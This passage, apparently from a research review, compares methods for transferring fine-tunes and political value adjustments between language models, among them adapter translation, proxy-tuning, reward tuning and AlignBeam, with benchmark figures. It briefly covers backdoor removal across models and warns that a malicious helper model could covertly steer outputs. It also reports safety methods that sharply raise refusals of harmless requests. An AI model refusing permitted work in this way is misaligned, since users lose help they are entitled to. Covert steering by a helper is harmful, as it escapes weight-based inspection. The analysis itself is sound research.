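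Farhadzadeh and colleagues mostly tested LoRA-X by moving painting styles between image generators. Their one test on text used two checkpoints of TinyLlama, which have the same architecture. LoRA-X also can't help anyone who already has an ordinary adapter.

Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-LoRA*, do work with ordinary adapters. For each matrix that the adapter changes, their method

1. finds the 320 strongest pairs of directions in the old model's matrix and in the new model's;
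2. fits a conversion from the old directions to the new ones;
3. measures how much of the adapter's change lies along each old direction, and applies the same amounts along the new ones.

With s for source and t for target, and only the strongest directions kept in each U and V, the new model's change is

ΔW_t = U_t (U_sᵀ ΔW_s V_s) V_tᵀ

(The formula in *Cross-LoRA* itself uses the converted directions in both places, which only works when the two matrices are the same size.)

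The fitted conversion is weaker evidence of a match than it looks. The directions in each set are at right angles to one another, so there is always a conversion that turns one set exactly into the other, whatever the two matrices do. It pairs the directions in order of strength, even if the paired directions have different functions.

The method also discards any part of the change that lies outside the old matrix's 320 strongest directions. Xia and colleagues expect this loss to be negligible, because those directions account for over 99 per cent of the matrix. But that figure describes the original weights, and LoRA training tends to add strong directions that the original weights lack.

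Xia and colleagues tried the method on four models of about 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and four multiple-choice tests, which gives 16 results. The best was Gemma-2-2B's on the harder half of ARC, a set of school science questions, where it scored 71.4 per cent without an adapter, 73.6 with an adapter trained directly and 75.2 with a transferred one. But in 12 of the 16 results, the transferred adapter changed the score by 0.2 points or less. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, direct training raised Llama-3.2-3B's score from 56.6 to 60.9, while the transferred adapter raised it to 56.7.

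The paper's text gives an average gain over the unadapted models of 0.848 per cent for Cross-LoRA and 0.976 per cent for direct training, but the 16 results in its table average 0.67 and 1.32 per cent. By the table's figures, Cross-LoRA achieved about half the gain of direct training, and two results accounted for four fifths of Cross-LoRA's gain. Resizing the adapter without any alignment scored 83.2 per cent on the easier ARC questions, against 83.3 for Cross-LoRA, though it did worse on the harder ones. Cross-LoRA is quick to try, since a transfer took six minutes on one graphics card and nine on another.

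### Translating an adapter through the activations

Kari (2025), in *Activation Manifold Projection*, objects that fixed weights are only an indirect guide to what a model does, and matches the activations instead. The method, called CAST, keeps the old adapter as it is and puts a converter on either side of it. For an activation x in the new model, it computes

x′ = P₁x, then Δy′ = BAx′, then Δy = P₂Δy′

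P₁ maps the new model's activation into the old model's activation space, the old adapter computes its change there, and P₂ maps that change back. Every step is a matrix multiplication, so the chain equals (P₂B)(AP₁), an ordinary LoRA adapter for the new model.

Only P₁ and P₂ need training. Kari trains them on general web text for 1,000 steps per pair of models, and rewards the new model for matching the old one's output probabilities and final activations. This requires no examples of the task. The reward has a drawback for somebody upgrading, because it also encourages the new model to match the old one where the old one was worse.

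Kari, who works at the company Manceps, reports that the adapters transferred from Llama-2-7B to Mistral-7B reached about 85 to 95 per cent of a retrained adapter's performance, compared with about 60 to 70 per cent for Cross-LoRA. This evidence is thin because the paper gives only ranges, not the underlying scores, and the Cross-LoRA figure is an estimate from results in similar settings. The paper also omits Mistral-7B's score before adaptation, so readers can't tell how much the adapter contributed.

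### Retention and recovered lift

Kari's percentages measure retention, the transferred adapter's score as a share of the score from direct training. Recovered lift compares only the gains. If a_b is the new model's score with no adapter, a_m its score with the transferred adapter and a_L its score with an adapter trained directly, then

retention = a_m / a_L

recovered lift = (a_m − a_b) / (a_L − a_b)

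Geist (2026), in *PorTAL*, shows how far apart the two can be. Qwen3-8B averaged 0.667 over 14 multiple-choice tasks without an adapter and 0.795 with adapters trained directly. With adapters that Geist transferred using a version of Cross-LoRA, it averaged 0.685, so

retention = 0.685 / 0.795 = 86 per cent

recovered lift = (0.685 − 0.667) / (0.795 − 0.667) = 0.018 / 0.128 = 14 per cent

Retention is high because it counts everything the new model could already do. With no adapter, Qwen3-8B has a retention of 0.667 / 0.795, or 84 per cent. A retention of 86 per cent, which is within Kari's range for CAST, is only two percentage points better than using no adapter.

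The problem is worst where fine-tuning adds little. In the 16 results from Xia and colleagues, direct training raised the average score by less than one point, so the unadapted models already had a retention of 98.8 per cent. Geist counts Cross-LoRA among the papers that report retention, which is unfair because Xia and colleagues published all three scores needed to calculate the recovered lift. A test of values could mislead in the same way. If the new model already gives the wanted answer to most questions, retention will be high even when the adapter has failed on the rest.

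Recovered lift divides by the gain from direct training, so it is informative only where that gain is clear. On the easier ARC questions, Llama-3.2-3B scored 82.60 per cent without an adapter, 82.29 after direct training and 83.31 after transfer. The transferred adapter improved the score, but its recovered lift is minus 229 per cent because direct training lowered the score.

The 14 per cent figure is also an imperfect measure of Cross-LoRA as published. Geist tested a version that aligns activations, whereas Xia and colleagues align weights, and he was comparing it with his own method.

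### Retraining on synthetic examples

*Trans-LoRA* (Wang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) trains a new adapter on synthetic data that imitates the original training data, rather than translating the old adapter. It is meant for cloud companies that host customers' adapters but may not keep the customers' training examples.

While the original examples are still available, the user trains a filter alongside the adapter to distinguish the real questions from synthetic ones. To switch to a new model, the user shows it five of the original examples and has it generate similar ones. The filter rejects those it classifies as synthetic. The old model, with its adapter, then answers the remaining questions, and the user trains a new adapter to reproduce those answers on the new model.

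On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks, Llama-2-7B scored 43.3 per cent with its adapters. The larger Llama-2-13B scored 37.9 without adapters and 43.4 with the transferred ones. The choice of questions mattered a great deal:

| Questions used for the transfer | Llama-2-13B score (per cent) |
|---|---|
| No transfer | 37.9 |
| Random Wikipedia text | 37.3 |
| The five original examples only | 39.8 |
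| Synthetic questions, unfiltered | 42.0 |
| Synthetic questions, filtered | 43.4 |

The method also worked between model families. Llama-2-7B's adapters raised Gemma-7B's score from 37.8 to between 44.1 and 45.4, depending on which model supplied the filter. The gains were smaller on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, where Llama-2-13B's score rose from 53.7 to 55.1.

Wang and colleagues call the transfer lossless, meaning that the result beats both the old adapted model and the new unadapted one. Their main comparisons don't include an adapter trained directly on the new model, so we don't know how much of the improvement from direct training the transfer recovers. The method doesn't require keeping the original data, but it still requires training, which took about ten hours per task on one graphics card.

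Using the method for value adaptation raises a further difficulty, because in these experiments the new model wrote the questions. A model trained by its developer to avoid Tiananmen might produce few usable questions about it, and the new adapter would then learn least about the most important subject. Wang and colleagues saw a similar but milder failure on a task about ambiguous pronouns, where the model copied the format of the questions but offered no correct option. Showing it 15 original examples instead of five improved the final result by 13 per cent. A different model could also write the questions, since the method works with any generator that follows detailed instructions.

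### Generating an adapter from a description

Another approach is to train a network that produces adapters on demand, instead of moving a finished one. A network that outputs another network's weights is called a hypernetwork. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) did this with an earlier kind of adapter, and *Text-to-LoRA* (2025), by Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues at Sakana AI, did it with LoRA. In *Text-to-LoRA*, the user describes a task, and the hypernetwork returns A and B for every layer that the adapter changes.

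Charakorn and colleagues describe two ways to train a hypernetwork of this kind. The first trains it to reproduce a library of existing adapters from their descriptions. The second inserts each generated adapter into the frozen language model and adjusts the hypernetwork according to how well the model then answers. With the second method, results on unfamiliar tasks improved as the number of training tasks grew. Most of the hypernetwork's parameters are in its last layer, because even a small adapter contains many numbers. *SHINE* (2026) also lists output size among the main difficulties of the approach.

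Text descriptions are appealing for value adaptation because people can read them. *vSFT* (2026) points out that users can store and edit such adapters as text and generate the weights only when they need them. A school network could keep its value profile as a written charter. But a charter leaves a lot open to interpretation, since "Be neutral on abortion" might mean declining to answer, setting out the main positions or sticking to the law. The user would have to test the model to find out which of these the hypernetwork had produced.

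Text-to-LoRA works only with the model it was trained on. Its 2026 successors mainly widen the range of inputs the hypernetwork can take, which is useful but doesn't make an adaptation portable. *SHINE* turns a passage of context into an adapter in a single pass. *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) generates a separate adapter for each query, and *vSFT* repeatedly updates an AI agent's weights in response to a supervisor's comments.

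LoRAGen, from 2025, produces adapters for different architectures, according to Geist. Its inputs are codes for the task, the layer, and the part of the layer to be changed. It learns by reproducing existing adapters, so someone has to train a collection of them first.

### PorTAL

Geist published PorTAL in July 2026 for Ramp Labs, the research group of the American financial technology company Ramp. It divides the work of producing an adapter between three components:

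- a task code, a list of 256 numbers for each task;
- a core network, which turns a task code and a layer code into two small matrices, Â and B̂, of a fixed standard width;
- a converter for each language model, which stretches these matrices to the model's own dimensions.

The converter computes A = ÂP_in and B = P_outB̂. Geist trained the task codes and the core on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B together. To move to a new model, he froze the codes, the core and the new model's own weights, and trained only a new converter on examples of the same tasks.

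The tasks were 14 standard multiple-choice tests of reading, reasoning and knowledge. Ramp Labs' *PorTAL* page gives these average scores for two models that the core had not seen:

| Target model | No adapter | PorTAL | Direct LoRA | Retention | Recovered lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.667 | 0.792 | 0.795 | 99.6% | 98% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.595 | 0.767 | 0.778 | 98.6% | 94% |

Gemma-3-4B is the more impressive case because it comes from Google and has a different architecture and tokeniser. Scores varied by about 0.004 between repeated runs, which equals roughly three points of recovered lift on Qwen3-8B. The 98 per cent may therefore be 95 or 100, but that is still far above Cross-LoRA's 14 per cent.

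PorTAL also needed less data. On Qwen3-8B it reached a score of about 0.77 with roughly 500 examples per task, while direct training needed about 1,000. (Both methods score lower here than in the table because Geist measured them at the end of each run instead of at its best point.) Halving the examples also roughly halves the computation on the new model. Still, with 500 examples for each of 14 tasks, up to 7,000 examples help to train one converter. An organisation with a single value profile would have far fewer, and Geist did not test that situation.

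Some tasks fell well below the average. Ten of the 14 recovered roughly 80 to 110 per cent of the lift, but OpenBookQA recovered about 42, WinoGrande 57 and HellaSwag 61. Geist attributes this to tasks competing for the shared core during training, with the most unusual ones losing out. Doubling the rank of the generated adapters only changed which task did poorly. If many value profiles were stored in one core, the most distinctive might therefore transfer worst.

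It is also unclear how much the core carries over, because every task that Geist scored on a new model had also supplied examples for training that model's converter. A harder test would train the converter on 13 tasks and try the fourteenth without any examples. Another would freeze a core filled with random numbers to measure how well the converter performs without a trained core. Geist reports neither test. A version trained entirely on Qwen3-8B scored 0.785, so reusing the old core didn't hurt performance, but that comparison doesn't show how much it helped.

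All of this comes from the company's own report, and no independent team appears to have published a replication.

### Multiple-choice scores and values

Geist tested PorTAL on multiple-choice questions, counting the answer to which the model gave the highest probability, adjusted for length, as its choice. The models did not have to write anything. A model could pass a political test of this kind and still write an evasive paragraph when someone asks the same question in their own words. Xia and colleagues also used multiple-choice tests. Wang and colleagues included programming and arithmetic, where the model writes its own answer, but those answers are easy to mark as right or wrong. None of these studies tested moral or political questions.

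The closest evidence concerns refusals. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) learned maps between the activations of different models and used them to transfer two safety behaviours: refusing harmful requests and removing backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. They transferred direct interventions on the activations, not finished adapters, but the result suggests that a manner of answering can cross between models. Refusal may be an easy case, however, because most chat models already refuse some requests, so the behaviour has a counterpart in the new model. A particular newspaper's line on immigration may have no such counterpart.

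Someone who still has the training examples can train a new adapter on the new model, and PorTAL would at best reduce the number of examples and the amount of computing needed. A person who has downloaded a stranger's adapter has no examples and no filter, so they can't use PorTAL or the full version of Trans-LoRA. They could still try Cross-LoRA, which usually changed very little, or CAST, for which nobody has published the underlying scores.

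## Can a fine-tune be applied while the model generates text, without changing its weights?

A user can apply a fine-tune during generation by running a small fine-tuned model alongside the new model and using it to correct the new model's logits before each token. On general chat behaviour, this can come close to direct fine-tuning. It also works for someone who has downloaded a stranger's adapter without the training examples, because the correction can be computed from the old model and its adapter. But the extra models have to run for every token, and most versions of the method require the old and new models to share a vocabulary.

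### A fine-tune as a difference in probabilities

Let π_ref(y|x) be the probability that a model gives answer y to prompt x before fine-tuning, and π_ft(y|x) the probability afterwards. Then

log π_ft(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + [log π_ft(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

This holds for any two models because the first and last terms cancel. It becomes useful if the difference in brackets, the behaviour delta, is about the same for a small model as for a large one. A user could then fine-tune only the small model and add its behaviour delta to the large model's log-probabilities.

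Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, proposed this as "emulated fine-tuning" and justified it with a result from reinforcement learning. Training of that kind often rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving too far from where it started. It looks for the probabilities π that maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

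Here r is the reward for an answer, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and β sets the size of the penalty. The solution is

π(y|x) = (1/Z) π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With β = 1 and r equal to the behaviour delta, the formula gives exactly π_ft. So the behaviour delta of any fine-tuned model works as a reward, and a user can put another model's π_ref into the same formula.

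The mathematics doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning the large model directly would have produced the same behaviour delta. Z is also a sum over every possible answer, which is too many to compute, so Mitchell and colleagues use an approximation that rescales at each token instead.

### A worked example

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, developed almost the same method in parallel and called it proxy-tuning. They write it in logits:

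s = s_M + (s_M+ − s_M−)

M is the large model, and M− and M+ are the small model before and after fine-tuning. Logits and log-probabilities give the same result, because they differ by an amount that is the same for every token and cancels out.

Suppose someone asks whether soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, and the vocabulary has only three tokens. All the numbers are invented.

| Next token | s_M | s_M+ | s_M− | Corrected s | Probability before | Probability after |
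|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 24.5% | 92.6% |
| "No" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| "Sorry" | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 66.5% | 4.6% |

For "Yes", the corrected logit is 2.0 + (3.0 − 1.0) = 4.0. The exponentials of the three corrected logits are 54.60, 1.65 and 2.72, which add up to 58.97, so the probability of "Yes" is 54.60 / 58.97, or 92.6 per cent.

The small fine-tuned model alone would output "No" 11.1 per cent of the time, but the combination does so only 2.8 per cent of the time. This is because the large model already gave "Yes" a higher probability than "No", while the small model gave "No" the higher probability before fine-tuning. The method therefore keeps some of the large model's better knowledge.

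But the correction reflects the change the small model needed, and the large model may need a bigger one. If its developer had trained it harder to avoid the subject, its logit for "Sorry" might be 8.0. The same correction would lower that to 6.0, and the model would still start with "Sorry" 88 per cent of the time. Anyone using a lightly restricted small model to correct a heavily restricted large one could have this problem.

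### How close proxy-tuning comes to direct fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues used Meta's Llama 2 models, which come in a base and a Chat version at each size. They corrected the 13B and 70B base models with the difference between 7B Chat and 7B base, then compared the results with Meta's 13B and 70B Chat models. The last column gives the recovered lift at 70B, calculated from the other scores.

| Test (per cent) | 7B Chat alone | 70B base | 70B base, corrected | 70B Chat | Gap closed |
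|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (open-ended instructions, win rate) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97 |
| GSM (school word problems) | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53 |
| ToxiGen (toxic answers, lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65 |
| TruthfulQA, written answers | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121 |

On average, Liu and colleagues report, proxy-tuning closed 91.1 per cent of the gap at 13B and 88.1 per cent at 70B. (The rounded scores in the table average 87 per cent.)

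Most of that gap, however, is the difference between a model that hardly follows instructions and one that does. By the same calculation, 7B Chat on its own closes 76 per cent of the gap at 70B and 87 per cent at 13B. Combining it with the large model therefore adds about 11 percentage points at 70B and 5 at 13B. A user would have to decide whether the gain at 70B justifies running a model ten times the size.

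The correction's effect also varied by type of behaviour. It removed toxic answers completely but closed only half the gap in arithmetic. On code, where the small model was a specialist version of Llama 2, the corrected 13B model scored 65.7 per cent, below both the directly fine-tuned model (78.6) and the small specialist alone (68.9).

Results on TruthfulQA, which contains misleading questions, are encouraging for value adaptation. When asked who really caused the attacks of 11 September 2001, the small untuned model favoured a conspiracy theory, while the correction favoured the truth. The corrected 70B model's written answers were true 92.3 per cent of the time, compared with 85.8 per cent for 70B Chat, although they were slightly less informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that correcting the output may preserve knowledge that direct fine-tuning damages.

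The correction can also produce text that the large model would almost never write on its own. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on word problems whose solutions end in a peculiar format, and the corrected large model used that format in at least 99.7 per cent of its answers. A fixed format is much easier to impose than a political position, but the result at least shows that a low initial probability doesn't rule out a change.

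### Adjusting values at run time

Since the behaviour delta stays separate from the large model, the user can change its strength or mix it with another. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B, one on examples of helpful answers and one on examples of harmless answers. These aims conflict when, for example, someone asks how to steal a neighbour's guitars. They then combined the two implied rewards as

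r_λ = λ r_help + (1 − λ) r_safe

At λ = 1 the model's output is steered only toward helpfulness, at λ = 0 only toward avoiding harm, and values in between mix the two. Changing λ shifted the model's behavior smoothly between these extremes without retraining. Applying the same mixtures to the 70B base model gave more helpfulness for the same amount of harm.

An organisation with several value profiles could similarly keep one large model and a small fine-tuned model for each profile, then choose which small model to use for each request. Mixing two profiles is less promising, because half of a Catholic school's profile and half of a secular school's might not make a coherent set of answers, whereas help and harm lie on something like a scale. Mitchell and colleagues didn't test anything like this.

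They also used emulated fine-tuning to measure what each stage of training contributes. Adding a small model's behaviour delta to a large base model achieved nearly 70 per cent of the improvement in factual accuracy that a large fine-tuned model has over a small one. Adding a large model's delta to a small base model mostly improved helpfulness. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored the answers. It agreed with human fact-checkers on only 61 of 100 sampled answers, but when the team closely examined 30 of the disagreements, GPT-4 was right in 77 per cent of them.

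### One extra model instead of two

*Portable Reward Tuning* uses the formula from reinforcement learning to replace the two small models with a single reward model. The trainer freezes a base model with probabilities π_pt and trains the reward model r_θ beside it, so that the combination

π_θ(y|x) = (1/Z) π_pt(y|x) exp(r_θ(x, y)/λ)

gives a high probability to the answers in the training examples. (λ is now the size of the penalty, called β above, and the method sets it to 1.) The reward model starts as a copy of the base model, and the training examples and procedure are the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. To upgrade, the user replaces π_pt with the new model's probabilities and keeps r_θ. In practice, that means adding the reward model's scores to the new model's log-probabilities at each token.

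The formula has a limited guarantee. If the old and new base models' probabilities differ by at most ε in KL divergence, the two adapted models differ by at most an amount proportional to √ε, provided that no token's reward is extreme compared with the average. So a minor update should leave the adapted behaviour mostly intact. But users usually upgrade because the new model is substantially different, and the guarantee is weak in that case.

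In tests on Llama, Qwen and Falcon models, portable reward tuning was about as accurate as emulated fine-tuning at arithmetic and following instructions. The tests included the upgrade from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5. The gain in speed depended heavily on the models:

| Milliseconds per token | New model alone | With two extra models | With one reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 13B | 26.0 | 39.8 | 27.8 |
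| Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3 8B | 17.1 | 24.4 | 22.7 |

The added time fell from 53 to 7 per cent with the Llama 2 models, but only from 43 to 33 per cent with the Llama 3 models. Portable reward tuning also can't use an existing fine-tune, because someone has to train the reward model on the original examples. The stranger's adapter would still need the two-model version.

In *Transferable Post-training via Inverse Value Learning*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2024) train a very similar helper, which they call a value network. "Value" here is the reinforcement learning term for the reward expected from taking an action, not a moral value. For a language model, the action is choosing the next token, and the network learns from example answers which tokens to score higher.

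Lu and colleagues first tried to make the helper very small. A single added layer learned to sound like an assistant but not to solve problems, and scored more than 3 points below full fine-tuning on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10. A 7B network with random starting weights did only slightly better. The helper evidently has to be a pretrained language model, so there is a limit to how little compute it can use.

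They then trained a 7B value network alongside Llama 2 7B and added it to larger models. On MT-Bench, the 13B model with the value network scored 6.34, against 6.23 after direct fine-tuning. The 70B model scored 6.56 with the value network and 7.08 after direct fine-tuning. On IFEval, a stricter test of following instructions, the models with the value network fell further behind direct fine-tuning, scoring 26.3 per cent against 36.3 at 13B and 33.3 against 46.6 at 70B.

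The network did much worse at preventing toxic answers. The 70B model gave toxic answers on ToxiGen 43.6 per cent of the time with the network, and none after direct fine-tuning. But the 7B model still gave toxic answers 49.8 per cent of the time after direct fine-tuning on the same examples, so a network trained at that size had learned little that could prevent them in a larger model. Liu and colleagues had used Meta's 7B Chat, which gave no toxic answers, to correct the 70B model, and the corrected model gave none either.

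The helper passes on what the small model learned, and a large model might have learned more from the same examples. *Portable Reward Tuning* found that the 1B Falcon3 model used in training had barely improved at programming, and that adding its reward model made the 7B and 10B models score worse than they did with no adaptation. Before correcting a large model's political answers, a newspaper should therefore check that the small one has learned to give the answers it wants.

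### Models with different vocabularies

All these methods work only if the models share a vocabulary. A user who switches to another developer's model, or even to a newer generation from the same developer, often loses that match. One model may treat "hypothesis" as a single token while another splits it in two, and token number 500 may represent different text in each.

Lu and colleagues moved 1.1B-parameter value networks from Llama 2's vocabulary to Llama 3's by matching each token to the most similarly spelled token in the other vocabulary. Only a network they had trained on three sizes of model, one after another, produced acceptable text, and it still did worse than networks that shared Llama 3's vocabulary.

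*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the mismatch by converting every model's predictions to bytes, the units in which computers store text. The 256 possible bytes are the same for every model. An unaccented English letter takes one byte, and a common Chinese character takes three.

Suppose the text so far ends in "hypot", and a model gives 50 per cent to "hypothesis", 30 per cent to "hypothetical" and 20 per cent to "hypotenuse" (invented figures). The next byte is "h" with a probability of 80 per cent and "e" with a probability of 20 per cent. In general, the method finds every valid way of dividing the text into tokens in which the last token reaches or passes the end of the text. It groups these by the next byte and adds up the probabilities in each group.

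Once three models with different tokenisers all predict bytes, the user can apply the proxy-tuning formula to the bytes' log-probabilities. The method works with byte-pair encoding, which most open-weight models use. Finding the possible ways to divide the text into tokens adds little work, but generating one byte at a time takes more steps than generating whole tokens.

### AlignBeam

Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *ALIGNBEAM*, use whole tokens to transfer one particular behaviour, refusing harmful requests. Fine-tuning a model for medicine or finance can weaken its refusals, and the team, at the company Lexsi Labs, wanted to restore them using a small safe model from a different family. Their method, AlignBeam, works as follows:

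1. It takes the safe model's 50 most probable next tokens, turns each into text and looks for a single token with the same text in the other model's vocabulary. Between model families, about 12 per cent have no such match, and the method drops them.
2. For each match, it averages the two models' probabilities, with equal weight by default.
3. It starts three different answers this way and continues each for a few tokens, usually six in all.
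4. The specialist model finishes all three answers alone, and a small judge model picks the least harmful.

Proxy-tuning subtracts the untuned small model's predictions from the tuned one's, so it adds only what fine-tuning changed. AlignBeam has no such subtraction and mixes in all of the safe model's predictions, along with any excessive caution they reflect.

Chawla and colleagues tested three specialist models and two base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as both the safe model and the judge. The average refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 38.1 to 91.5 per cent on AdvBench and from 25.9 to 76.4 per cent on HarmBench, two standard sets of such requests. Excluding the one model that already shared Qwen's vocabulary, the averages rose from 24.6 to 90.4 and from 17.0 to 75.3, so the method works across vocabularies. The method also raised the AdvBench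 rate of Llama 3.1 70B from 16.4 to 87.3 per cent, although the safe model was more than 20 times smaller.

The size of the gain depends on whether one counts refusals or harmless answers. Chawla and colleagues counted refusals by searching the answers for 22 phrases such as "I cannot" and "sorry". When they had a separate model judge whether each AdvBench answer was harmful, the average share of safe answers rose from 66.5 to 97.2 per cent. This gain was smaller because base models often reply with harmless nonsense, which counts as safe but not as a refusal.

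About two thirds of the gain on AdvBench came from parts of the procedure other than the safe model's training. The full method raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusals from 17.5 to 94.4 per cent, and the procedure still raised them to 69.4 per cent when the safe model was replaced with its base version, which has no safety training.

AlignBeam also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On a set of 100 harmless requests, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate rose from 10 to 26 per cent. On XSTest, which mixes harmless requests that sound dangerous with some that a model should refuse, it rose from 5.6 to 40.0 per cent. The method barely affected accuracy in medicine and mathematics, but the team measured accuracy in a milder setting than the one that produced these refusal rates, with one answer instead of three, no judge and a more permissive prompt for the safe model.

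Starting Llama 3.1 8B's answers with a fixed sentence of refusal is much simpler than AlignBeam and worked about as well. It gave refusal rates of 97.7 per cent on AdvBench and 82.0 per cent on HarmBench, compared with AlignBeam's 94.4 and 79.6. It also refused 29 per cent of the 100 harmless requests, slightly more than AlignBeam's 26 per cent.

This works because a refusal depends largely on the first few words. Mixing in the safe model for just three tokens raised the refusal rate on AdvBench from 30.4 to 92.7 per cent. For the same reason, AlignBeam raised average refusals only from 19.5 to 21.0 per cent on WildJailbreak, a set of longer prompts that disguise a harmful request. The mathematics model sometimes began with a refusal and then answered anyway, so the team had to mix 20 tokens instead of six.

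AlignBeam intervenes only briefly, while a political slant may not appear until the third paragraph of an answer. With a helper model that discusses Tiananmen freely, AlignBeam might stop the original model from refusing to discuss it, but the original model would still write the account that followed. Proxy-tuning is better suited to changing that account because it corrects every token. None of the teams, including Chawla and colleagues, tested a set of political positions.

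### Running costs, access and control

Ordinary fine-tuning requires computation once, but helper models add to the computation for every answer, so the total depends on how heavily people use the model. The arithmetic for each token is roughly proportional to the number of weights used to process it. Two 7B helpers therefore add about 20 per cent to the arithmetic for a 70B model and more than double it for a 13B model. The helpers also need memory, and they have to process the whole conversation as well as the new tokens.

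Mitchell and colleagues reduced the delay with speculative decoding, in which the small fine-tuned model drafts several tokens and the other models check them all at once. This works well because the correction has very little effect on most tokens and a large effect on only a few. On a set of everyday science questions, speculative decoding raised the speed of a corrected Llama 2 70B from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second without changing the output. The 70B model alone generated 9.3 tokens per second, but it could use the same technique.

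AlignBeam takes 4.6 to 6.6 times as long as the unmodified model. On one 8B model, an answer took 16.9 seconds instead of 3.3. Much of the delay comes from writing three answers. A version that writes only one takes about twice as long as the unmodified model and keeps roughly 80 per cent of the gain in refusals. Chawla and colleagues found that proxy-tuning took around five times as long as normal, but they ran it in their own three-answer set-up, so this doesn't contradict the much smaller delays reported in *Portable Reward Tuning*.

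The user also needs the new model's logits or probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines has them, but an online service may return only finished text. Partial access can be enough. Liu and colleagues used small Llama 2 models to improve GPT-3.5's answers about recent events, although OpenAI kept GPT-3.5's weights secret and disclosed only the five highest log-probabilities at each step.

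Whoever runs the model can switch the correction off, because the new model's weights never change. A newspaper with its own servers can therefore compare answers with and without the correction and remove it if something goes wrong. But a ministry that distributes a model to schools can't be sure the correction will stay on, because a school could run the large model without it. Changing the weights would give the ministry only a little more control, since the original model is still available to download.

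Chawla and colleagues point out that replacing the safe model with a badly behaved one could steer the answers towards harm. An inspector who examined only the large model's weights would find nothing unusual, so anyone approving such a system has to test the models together.

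## Which released models have been given different values, and what was measured?

In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of China's DeepSeek-R1 that it had post-trained to discuss subjects the Chinese government censors.

By the end of 2026, several other developers had made similar changes to Alibaba's Qwen models. Five of these releases have figures for the percentage of answers that the developer counted as censored or slanted before and after the change. These percentages started between 22 and 90 per cent, and all fell below 5 per cent. Most of the developers used different tests, so the starting percentages are weak evidence of which model was worse. Almost all the work concerned answers about China. Each developer seems to have altered its model directly instead of carrying over an earlier adjustment, although it is unclear whether this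 was true of one project at the Israeli startup Hirundo.

### Retraining for other purposes

Retraining a Chinese model for another purpose may leave its political answers unchanged. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, studied Chinese models that Japanese companies had retrained for the Japanese market and found that some still gave answers that were politically correct by Chinese standards.

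Decision models are small models that decide what a larger AI system may answer, search for or do, and many of them are built on Qwen. Leybovich (2026), in *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias*, reports that Perplexity's rated requests about China 16 points out of 100 more deserving of restriction than comparable requests about other places. So the company behind R1 1776 later released a product with a restriction of the kind it had once removed. (Leybovich writes for Hirundo, which offers a fix.)

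A slant doesn't always pass from one model to another. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that CTGT, a San Francisco company, trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. When asked about Uyghur detention camps, a DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of them, while CTGT's model answered that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT's model may have avoided the slant because it was trained on DeepSeek's answers, whereas the Japanese companies started from Chinese weights.

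Anyone who wants a Chinese open-weight model to give different political answers has to decide what those answers should be, and should train the model specifically to give them.

### Arete-27B

Nous Research, an AI company in Austin, Texas, designed its earlier Hermes 3 models to adopt whatever worldview the user's instructions set, according to The Decoder's *Nous Research's new Hermes 3 AI models promise high controllability*. The company trained a worldview into Arete-27B, which it released on 6 November 2026. Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes the aim as reinforcing "Western values" in Qwen3.8-27B. The company chose that model because it was the best one for running locally and because it often refused, deflected or took the Chinese Communist Party's line on sensitive topics.

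Nous's test gives the most precise indication of what it meant by Western values. The test has 803 prompts about freedom of expression, state ideology, the state and the free market, education, data privacy and surveillance, democracy, and the environment. For each prompt, Nous took two to four facts from a dated English-language source, such as a statute, news story or research report, and noted the language the Chinese government uses on the subject.

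Grok 4.7, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, graded the answers without being told which model had written them. It gave two scores:

- The fact score runs from 0 to 5. An answer that states every required fact gets 5, and one that misses exactly one fact gets 4. An answer that states none of the facts, or denies even one of them, gets 0.
- An answer counts as propaganda if it adopts the Chinese state's account as its own. Grok had to quote the phrase that showed this. Reporting the official line as the official line doesn't count.

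Nous developed the grading instructions on 25 prompts that people had also graded, and revised the instructions three times where Grok's grades differed from the human grades. It also removed training prompts that overlapped with the test.

| Model | Average fact score | Answers with propaganda |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 3.96 | 0.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 3.22 | 0.6% |
| GLM 5.3 (Chinese) | 3.10 | 15% |
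| Arete-27B | 2.98 | 0.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.58 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Chinese) | 2.39 | 16% |
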